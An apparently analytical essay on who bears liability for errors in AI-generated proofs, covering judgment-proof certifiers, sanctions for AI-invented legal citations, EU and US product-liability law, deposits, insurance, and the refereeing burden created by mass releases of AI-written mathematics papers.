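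### What a certifier expects to pay

Suppose that a certifier, someone who vouches for a claim so that others can rely on it, signs a statement that a piece of software is safe. If she is wrong, other people lose an amount D. A court can take no more than the assets she owns, A. Let p be the probability that the victims discover the error, sue and win. Her expected payment for a wrong certificate is then

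p·min(D, A)

where min(D, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when A is smaller than D. A person who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, exactly as he would if the harm had been $30,000. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full amount judgment-proof.

Suppose a careful check takes the certifier hours that she values at $4,000 and cuts the chance of a wrong certificate from 10% to 1%. The harm D is $100,000, and we assume for now that every victim sues and wins, so p = 1. If she can pay in full, the check saves her an expected 9% of $100,000, or $9,000, so she does it. If she owns only $30,000, it saves her an expected $2,700, so she skips it. Skipping it saves her $4,000 of work but raises the expected harm by $9,000, of which other people bear $6,300. The check is worth its cost to her only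 if she owns more than about $44,000. If she owns nothing, liability gives her no reason to spend any time checking.

Shavell showed that the legal standard also affects how much care people take. Under strict liability, a certifier pays for any harm her mistake causes, however careful she was. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she failed to take proper care, so a careful check removes her liability entirely. With $42,000 in assets, she would skip the check under strict liability, where it saves her $3,780, and do it under negligence, where it saves her $4,200. Strict liability also leads people without enough assets to take on too much risky work, so a certifier who cannot pay for her mistakes will sign more certificates than she should.

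A low p weakens liability in a different way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates injurers who cannot pay from those who are not caught, two cases that earlier writers had treated as one. If only 40% of victims win, even a rich certifier saves just $3,600 by checking, so it will not check. A court could correct this by awarding two and a half times the harm, but a higher award does not deter someone who could not pay the original sum. An error deep inside a long proof may go unnoticed for years, so an AI prover with few assets behind it would combine both problems.

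### Professions that sign

In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung, and the engineering firm approved the drawings without calculating whether the new connection would hold. Missouri took away the licences of the two engineers in charge. Victims can also sue engineers for negligence, and most firms carry insurance against such claims.

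A company can sue its auditors, who give an opinion on whether its accounts are fair, and regulators can fine or ban them. The law limits who else may sue. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court decided that auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had bought shares in reliance on published accounts. The judges worried about unlimited claims from strangers, since anyone may read published accounts. Anyone may also read a published proof, so its author could expect similar protection.

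Lawyers can be held liable for negligent advice. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also makes them responsible for what they file. A lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. A judge can fine or otherwise sanction a lawyer who breaches the rule.

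All three professions license people who own something, can lose their livelihood and sign few enough documents to check each one. A model has no assets, so A is zero, and nobody can sue it, because the law does not recognise it as a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a legal summary that US judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The victim of a wrong AI proof has to find a person or company behind the model to sue.

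### Whom the victim can sue

Suppose a security firm uses a developer's AI prover to show that a bank's software can never pay the same invoice twice. The proof has a wrong step, an employee signs the report without noticing it, and the bank loses $10 million. The firm is the deployer, the business that uses the model to serve its clients.

The bank has a contract only with the firm. If that contract limits claims to the firm's fee of $200,000, the bank recovers 2% of its loss. The firm can seek compensation from the developer, but AI companies' standard terms typically warn that the output may be wrong and limit claims to roughly what the customer has paid. A contractual cap has the same effect on incentives as a lack of assets, so A in the formula is the price of a year's subscription even if the developer is worth billions.

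The bank could have bargained for a higher cap. People outside the contract, such as a supplier who went bankrupt when the bank's payments stopped, have to rely on negligence law, and courts in most US states seldom compensate them for purely financial losses. The employee is the only person who vouched for the proof by name, but the bank would gain little by suing her, since she probably owns far less than $10 million.

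### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, including when the defect arises from updates under its control. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

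The directive would give victims of a wrong proof limited help. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, so the bank could claim nothing. A patient harmed by an infusion pump whose software had a faulty safety proof could sue the pump's manufacturer. She would have more trouble suing the supplier of the proof. An AI prover sold as software is a product under the directive, but a PDF that it wrote probably is not, because the recitals, which guide the directive's interpretation, exclude information from the definition of a product.

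The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which would protect the volunteers behind a proof assistant if its kernel accepted a false proof. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on carelessness, including some that the product rules leave out. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Such claims now depend on each member state's national law.

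In the United States, liability is mainly a matter of state law, and courts have long hesitated to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A proof that certifies software seems closer to a chart, but no leading case settles the question.

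A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. She let the product claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled. California went further by statute. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings.

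### What penalties for invented citations have achieved

Courts already hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in the briefs they sign. Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations when the judge questioned them. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total.

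Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected court decisions on material invented by AI since 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which the court only discussed the allegation. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 cases as of 23 November. The first three quarters of 2026 brought 462, 435 and 376 cases, and the fourth had brought 117 by that date. In June, by contrast, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported an eightfold increase over the previous year.

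Most of these cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Entries concerning lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. People without lawyers have no licence to lose and often little money, so they are the closest in the data to Shavell's judgment-proof actors. They are also the worst placed to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) documents from court decisions that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases.

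Penalties for lawyers are mostly small. Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The largest sum, $110,204.38 in an Oregon case, includes the opponents' legal costs. ComplexDiscovery reports a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*.

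Under this formula, a typical fine might not change lawyers' behavior much. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes $500 of a lawyer's time. A $3,000 fine alone makes checking worthwhile only if an unchecked brief has more than a one-in-six chance of leading to one. She may also lose the case, the client and her reputation, but for most briefs the chance of a fine is probably far below one in six.

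Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers from citing invented cases, and he blames the procedure as well as the amounts. A penalty deters if it is certain, severe and swift. Under Rule 11, a party who wants the other side sanctioned must first give it 21 days to withdraw the filing, so a lawyer who cites an invented case can avoid a sanction by deleting it. Some courts also require proof of bad faith when the judge, rather than the other side, initiates the sanctions. One lawyer who had cited three invented cases went unpunished for that reason, although the judge thought he might have been extremely careless. Rodriguez wants to abolish both protections for invented citations and let judges award legal costs on their own initiative.

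Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their errors afterward. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, but it also reduces the penalty for signing a brief without reading it.

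It is unclear whether liability caused the fall in 2026. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, Robert reports, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not fall consistently, although the newest model tested, GPT-5.1, is a year old. Some of the decline may also disappear, because Charlotin adds decisions as he learns of them and his data for recent months are probably incomplete.

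His counts cannot give an error rate either, since nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. A rise in cases could mean more errors or judges who are more alert. The counts also don't measure how carefully lawyers now work, and Garner points out in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* that no survey does. He compares the sanctions to speed cameras, which slow drivers only while they keep catching people. He expects the surviving errors to be of older, subtler kinds, such as stretching a real case beyond what it decided.

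*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) treats an invented case as the simplest failure, and a real source that does not support the claim as the harder one. The harder failure is closer to a wrong step in a proof. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to. Yet a Georgia trial court issued an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. If liability works imperfectly where checking takes minutes, it will probably work less well for a proof that takes an expert ten hours to read.

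The sanctions have worked better at repaying the people who did the checking. A Mississippi judge described a "creation-response imbalance", in which one party can produce a fake brief with a click while the other side and the court must examine every citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found the fake citations. A New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to those who exposed him, but Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

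Some people who should check are not paid for it. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis judge who found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's invented cases, though the judge did not punish him. An opponent is also a useful checker only if he does his own work. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case in which both sides had used AI.

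### Developer liability and insurance

The simplest proposal is to hold the developer liable, because it has more money than the signatory and more control over the model. This would require removing the contractual caps, at least for harm to outsiders. Developers would object that they cannot foresee every use of a prover, and that a bank that skips its own tests should bear part of the loss. Negligence law can address the second objection by dividing the damages. The first is harder to address because the same general-purpose model might write proofs about a card game and a reactor. A developer could guarantee proofs only for listed uses, so that buyers would know which proofs have no guarantee.

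Some possible losses exceed the assets of any company. Insurance is the usual remedy, but people who could not pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it if they cannot. Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out careful people who are poor.

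An insurer could observe some relevant facts about an AI prover, such as the share of its proofs that come with a computer-checked version or the number of errors in a random sample. A larger problem is that every copy of a model has the same faults. Ordinary insurance relies on accidents happening independently, but one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

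In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way around the limit that a company's assets place on damages. If a small accident shows that a company risked an uninsurable disaster, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk, so that the company pays while it still can. The scheme depends on small accidents that resemble the disaster, and on juries that can estimate its probability even though it has never happened.

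### Deposits with a challenge period

A prover could instead put down a deposit before anyone relies on its claim. Anyone who finds a mistake within a fixed period takes part of the deposit, and otherwise the prover gets it back. This solves the judgment-proof problem for amounts up to the deposit, because someone else already holds the money. Nobody has to sue, and the arrangement works whether or not the prover is a person.

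Some blockchains, public ledgers maintained by many computers, already work this way. In an optimistic rollup, an operator carries out transactions off the main blockchain and posts the result to it with a deposit. Challengers usually have about a week to object. If someone does, the two sides typically narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which the main blockchain repeats to see who was right.

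A proof in ordinary language has no single step that a machine can repeat. A challenger could name a doubtful step and require the prover to fill it in, repeatedly, until a referee or a proof assistant can decide. An AI prover can expand its arguments with little effort, but the referee's time is scarce, and a challenger could name steps just to cause trouble. Requiring a deposit from challengers, smaller than the prover's, would discourage this, but also discourage a doctoral student who is only 80% sure of an objection. Setting the size of the prover's deposit is as hard as setting an entry fee for new names.

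### Legal capacities for AI systems

Other scholars would change the law so that an AI system could itself have obligations. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and bring certain claims for harm. They want to prevent conflict between humans and AI systems. They argue that each side does best to strike first without these rights, and that trade would give both a reason to keep the peace. An AI system that owned property could also lose it, so A would no longer be zero.

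Making an AI prover liable for its own errors works only if it cares about losing its property and the property stays where a court can reach it. A system that can copy itself might pay its earnings to another copy. The company that made it could also deliberately make it judgment-proof, by giving it only a few thousand dollars and telling victims to sue it instead of the company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts protested that this would let manufacturers escape responsibility. A legislature could require a minimum deposit for every such system and keep the developer liable for any damages above it, but then the deposit and the developer's liability would provide most of the protection.

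Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the existing law on agents, people who act on behalf of others. An employer who cannot watch an agent all the time relies on incentives, monitoring and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these will work for AI agents, because pay does not motivate a system that does not want money, and the agents' decisions are hard to interpret and too fast and numerous for people to supervise. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure that makes the agents' actions visible and settles who is liable for them. For an AI prover, this could include a record of which model wrote each proof, who ran the model and who accepted the proof, so that anyone harmed by a wrong proof would know whom to sue.

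### Paying the checker

Liability and deposits both work only if someone finds the errors, and the expected reward for looking falls as provers improve. Suppose that reading a proof takes $2,000 worth of an expert's time, that she finds an error half the time when there is one, and that a successful challenge earns her $25,000. If 1% of proofs are wrong, her expected reward is 0.01 × 0.5 × $25,000 = $125, so she will not read the proof. The reward would have to be $400,000 to cover her time, or $4 million if one proof in a thousand were wrong.

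At the original reward, reading covers its cost only if at least 16% of proofs are wrong, since 0.16 × 0.5 × $25,000 = $2,000. If experts read only for the reward, a prover that is wrong 10% of the time will meet no challengers, and its unclaimed deposits will look like evidence of reliability. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu et al., 2015) describes a related problem for blockchains, which it calls the verifier's dilemma, in which computers that skip the checking get ahead of those that do it.

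A fixed fee for each proof removes the gamble, and AGMAI's request that laboratories help pay for the work of understanding their results is a step toward such a fee. But paying for a report does not guarantee that anyone has read the proof. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed a remedy for computations in their design for TrueBit (2017), a system that occasionally inserts deliberate errors and pays large rewards to those who find them.

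If an organiser planted errors in 10% of proofs, the expert above would break even at a reward of $40,000 for each one she found. The organiser would pay $2,000 per reading on average. Checking would be no cheaper, but the organiser would learn what share of planted errors its experts catch. It must record every planted error and remove it before anyone relies on the proof. Planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, or the experts will learn to find only the planted kind.

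They might also help with attention, which money alone does not ensure. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a proof is a different task, but a referee who has found nothing wrong in 200 AI proofs may well read the next one less closely.

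Who pays the checkers also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI company that hires experts to vouch for its proofs also chooses and pays its own checkers. A central fund could pay the experts instead, but repeating their work would cost more than repeating a pollution measurement, because a second reading of a long proof takes about as long as the first.

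## More proofs than experts can read

Paying checkers helps only while enough qualified people have time to do the work. Mathematics has usually had just enough checkers, because authors write slowly and most of them also referee. An AI prover writes faster, and whoever runs it may never referee.

### How slow writing protected referees

Suppose a producer spends B per month and each claim costs g to produce, so B/g claims arrive each month. An expert needs a hours to audit one claim, and the experts in the field can spare a total of H hours per month, so they can judge H/a claims. The backlog grows whenever B/g is larger than H/a.

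For a human author, g is mostly time. If a mathematician has 150 hours a month for research and needs 300 hours for a paper, she finishes one every two months. At nine hours per report, the middle of the range Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave, her papers need four and a half hours of refereeing a month. She can do that much refereeing in return with 3% of her research time. Most authors also referee, so H grows with the number of papers.

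In *Where will all the papers go?*, David Craven (2026), a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, thinks he could now write two papers a day on minor but useful questions in his field, and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. Over 20 working days he would write 40 papers. Refereeing them would take 360 hours, more than two people working full time could do in that time.

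Craven expects H to shrink as well. Editors choose referees they know or find by searching for authors in the area, and they will leave out people they regard as paper factories. The requests then fall on the remaining experts, who have less reason to accept them. People referee because they want others to referee their papers, and this exchange breaks down when many papers come from models that do not referee. The number of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. If journals received all the extra papers, they would need about 20,000 more hours of refereeing a month.

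Much of the 300 hours a human author spends on a paper goes to checking, since an author who doubts a lemma usually tries to prove it again before submitting. When a model writes the paper, it can reach the referee without anybody having done that work. The audit may also take longer. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that the hard parts of a human proof leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. An AI-polished proof can present routine and difficult steps as equally easy, so a referee can no longer save time by going straight to the difficult ones.

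### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October show how far the number of proofs can exceed what experts can read. The company sorted them into 372 families, one for each open problem. According to Leech and colleagues, it described 63% of these problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. One manuscript is 199 pages long.

An expert who spends 40 hours on each manuscript would need about 29,000 hours to read them all, or 16 years at 1,800 working hours a year. Most referees spend much less than 40 hours on a paper, but these are claimed solutions to open problems, and no human author can answer questions about them. Even at nine hours each, one reader would need more than three and a half years.

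The manuscripts cost far less to produce than to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. At $200 an hour for an expert, auditing the average problem's two manuscripts costs about $15,500, at least 15 times as much. The difference is smaller if each of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve used as much computing, because each success then cost between $1,100 and $11,000. But a company can buy more computing in a day, much faster than anyone can find more specialists in a narrow field.

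The release was still small, equal to about 11% of the mathematics papers that arXiv received in August. If 722 mathematicians had each taken one manuscript in their field, they could have audited the whole release in a week, but they could not do that every month.

Sources count the share with computer-checked proofs differently. The 42% that Leech and colleagues reported is a share of the problems, about 156 of them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) give the number as 162 papers, which would be 22% of the manuscripts. They probably counted problems, since 162 is 44% of the 372 problems. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, indexed about 100 of the families in theoretical computer science and related fields. He marks a family as formalised if the repository holds a Lean formalisation for it, which need not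 cover every paper in the family. OpenAI wrote only that it had formalised "many" of the proofs and would add more, so the share also depends on the date. It warned in the repository that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. The 14 repairs that Leech and colleagues counted came within the next three days. DeMillo and Lipton write that OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts "quietly", but the company announced the withdrawals in the repository's public revision history.

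Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This 62-page manuscript relies on two others in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Dependence can also save experts time, because auditing a shared argument helps them assess every manuscript that uses it. Four manuscripts cite the 199-page one, whose result restricts where the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, can equal zero. OpenAI published a Lean proof of that result, and someone outside the company repeated the check. A map of which manuscripts rely on which would show experts where to start.

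### Why the failed attempts matter

OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, compared with about 9% of some 4,000 problems in October. It said its ten August results cost less than $2,000 each, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems cost as much and went unsolved. Including failed attempts at the same price, each solution would have cost up to about $4,400 at a 45% success rate and $22,000 at 9%.

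Tao lists this as a general weakness of the evidence about AI and mathematics. Companies announce successes and not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. First Proof, which tests models on research problems, avoids this difficulty by setting the problems in advance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shares the company's attempts at all ten problems of the pilot round, including those that might be wrong. Experts graded four AI systems' answers to a later batch of ten new problems, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of them.

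The number of wrong proofs a model writes also affects how far a reader should trust its published proofs. Suppose a developer publishes every proof that passes its internal check, and the check passes every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. If a model writes 360 correct proofs and 3,640 wrong ones, about 396 will be published, and about 36 of those, or 9%, will be wrong. If it writes 360 correct proofs and only 360 wrong ones, the same check will leave about 1% of the published proofs wrong.

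The total of 4,000 problems is therefore useful to a reader but not enough. The model may have reported that it could not solve most of the other 3,600, or it may have written plausible false proofs of them that the company's checks caught. Errors can get through only if the model writes false proofs, and running it repeatedly on one problem until a proof passes produces more of them.

### Whether AI reviewers can close the gap

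If models can write proofs, they may also be able to check them. Many mathematicians already run their drafts through a model before posting them. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues looked for the effect of this habit in a study for MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics. He describes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples, which show that a theorem is false as written. After each counterexample was verified, they graded the errors by severity.

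| Worst finding in the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intended claim is clear, but the wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The number of papers with major errors fell from 39, a rate of 5.9%, to two out of 137. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of finding two or fewer would have been only about 1%, so some of the fall is probably real. Its size is uncertain because two cases in 137 papers are consistent with any true rate from about 0.2% to 5%.

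Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. More than a quarter of papers on arXiv in August and September acknowledged some use of AI. But he also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote, in which case recent papers would only look more reliable. His figures don't show which explanation is right. Human experts could find out by reading a sample of papers from each period without knowing what the model had found.

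The method also tests only whether a theorem is true as written, so a paper with a broken proof of a true theorem would count among those with no counterexample. Such papers may have become more common while false theorems became rarer.

Other tests suggest that AI reviewers find real mistakes. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had a model check a few dozen published papers and found that all five errors it reported were genuine. This is encouraging, but a reviewer whose reports are right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. He did not measure how many errors the model missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a language model that reviewed published AI research papers and found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them mathematical.

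AI review saves experts the most time when it finds a counterexample, because a person can often confirm one quickly. Suppose that confirmation takes an hour and that 6% of the mathematics papers posted in August contained a major error. Experts would then need about 375 hours to confirm these errors, compared with almost 57,000 hours to referee every paper at the usual rate. When the review finds nothing, it provides no comparable evidence that a proof is right, and the reader has to trust a reviewer that may miss the same mistakes as the prover. An AI company can also run the same review before it publishes, leaving outsiders with the errors the review misses.

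AI reviewers can therefore help experts reject papers more than accept them. Tao would use them as a filter, like today's plagiarism software, to flag missing verification, missing credit or incoherent writing. He does not believe journals can do without human referees. Some readers of Gehrunger's post objected even to using AI as a filter. One joked that an author who showed a model an unpublished manuscript might "get buckmastered", apparently referring to Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI. Another urged mathematicians not to use the products of companies that treat them badly.

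### Abundance or pollution

Tao wrote his essay in August, before the large release, and predicted its effects. He describes a chain of steps from open problem to established knowledge, in which someone generates a proof, checks it, writes it up clearly and gets other mathematicians to absorb it, until it reaches the textbooks. AI speeds up the beginning of the chain far more than the end, so proofs pile up before each later step. Journals, prizes and rules about who was first developed while proofs were scarce, and he expects them to work badly when proofs are abundant. Some of the strain, such as the pressure on referees and the growing length of major proofs, predates AI.

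DeMillo and Lipton blame OpenAI more directly, calling its release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They say the company filled a public space with text that costs almost nothing to produce and expected mathematicians to clean it up as unpaid content moderators. Because human attention is finite, they expect readers to fall behind in separating useful results from noise. They also deny that an unreadable machine proof is a proof at all, even if Lean has accepted it. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof.

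Some of their argument goes too far. They predicted that software would never accept formal proofs of truly interesting theorems, but the release included a Lean proof of the result on the zeta function. "Noise" is also a doubtful word for a collection with so many complete Lean proofs and, after four days, so few known faults. OpenAI defended the work as a way to advance human knowledge. The AGMAI mathematicians wanted it to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, but it replied that such tests help it develop tools for science, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

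An unread repository can still do harm. Anyone who was working on one of the 372 problems needs to know whether the claimed solution is right before she spends another year on the problem. The work of checking therefore falls first on the specialists who know each problem best, whether or not they wanted the help, even though DeMillo and Lipton insist that mathematicians have no duty to inspect the repository. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao made a similar point after the release when he warned that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more insightful ones.

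### Limits on submissions

The most direct response is to ration submissions. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions a month across all subjects. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap and explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators intervened only when someone went far above it. AI has made that limit unclear. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejected papers also count towards the limit because, as 闻乐 (2026) reports, they have already taken up moderators' time.

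arXiv's author cap has not reduced total submissions so far. In October, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 4% more than in September. The earlier rate, a doubling in two years, amounts to about 3% a month, so submissions grew at least as fast as before, although they might have grown faster without the cap. One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

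The limit is also high compared with human output. It allows one person to submit 24 papers a year, which would take more than 200 hours to referee. At that rate, one submitter would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI put on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the limit does not apply. If a journal set its own limit, an author could send the next paper elsewhere.

Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the rule, moderators' time determines how much science enters the record. That is a fair description, since such a limit is meant to lower B/g to what reviewers can handle. Its main fault is that it delays careful and careless papers alike. An author with three good results in October has to wait until November to post the third, while an author with two bad ones can post both in October.

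Craven asks why the output of language models should go to journals at all. Doctoral students need publications to get jobs, but an AI company gains more from a press release. Separate places for machine results would let referees keep their time for work by people. In *ProofForum*, Marco Trombetti (2026) describes one such site, which he built with friends and colleagues. Users post AI-generated proofs, and others can get credit for finding gaps, repairing them or vouching for the result. The site is also meant to record failed attempts, so that several groups don't pay to run the same computation. Trombetti has posted proofs there that he has not fully checked, hoping that someone who cares about a problem will read them.

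A forum makes the backlog visible and reviewing voluntary, which is better than sending proofs to referees who cannot easily refuse, but it does not make the backlog smaller. Trombetti's example leaves the whole audit to strangers, and there is no reason to expect them to read the proofs that most need reading. According to Tao, dozens of AI-generated proofs are already waiting on the website that lists Erdős's problems, and in many cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them.

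### Making the producer pay

A fee would raise g, and the money could pay for checking. IJCAI, a large AI conference, set a $100 fee for its 2026 meeting on every paper that shared an author with another submission. Nine hours of refereeing at $200 an hour costs $1,800, so a fee that covered it would be 18 times as high. To spare students, a journal could waive the fee for an author's first paper each year. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results, which pays for some of the reading after the release. Such money moves mathematicians' time from research to checking, but it does not create new specialists.

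An AI company could easily meet a requirement for a readable write-up, because a model can produce one. The harder job is what Trombetti calls humanisation, turning 50 pages of machine argument into five that a person can understand and reuse. Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, which would oblige someone to do this work. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if software has verified it. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI companies present their results at meetings of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and answer questions from the audience. They would accept "one genuinely interesting result" in place of 722 manuscripts.

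This test puts nearly all the work of checking back on the producer. If it takes 40 hours to understand a manuscript well enough to defend it in public, OpenAI's own staff would have had to spend the 16 working years before the release, and the company would probably have published far less. Correct results would then be delayed as long as wrong ones, although the delay would take up the company's own time.

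A talk is an imperfect test of whether an author understands a paper. In *A new type of paper mill*, Eric Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warns that companies could mass-produce correct papers with AI and sell the authorship. He notes that journals have no step for checking whether authors know what is in their papers, but adds that a poor talk may come from nerves, a language barrier or inexperience. Questions from specialists would probably reveal more than the talk, but they would also take specialists' time, perhaps an hour for each listener instead of 40 hours for each reader.

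Requiring a formal proof moves most of the work to the producer's computers, so experts only have to audit the formal statement. If that takes four hours per problem, the roughly 156 problems with complete Lean proofs in OpenAI's release would need about 600 hours. The company could have held back the others until it had formalised them or found someone who could explain them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an even stricter rule for a collection of open problems used to test models. The collection includes a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, so nobody has to read each AI-generated proof. Many problems don't meet that condition, but computers can often verify counterexamples, which made up 78 of OpenAI's 372 results.

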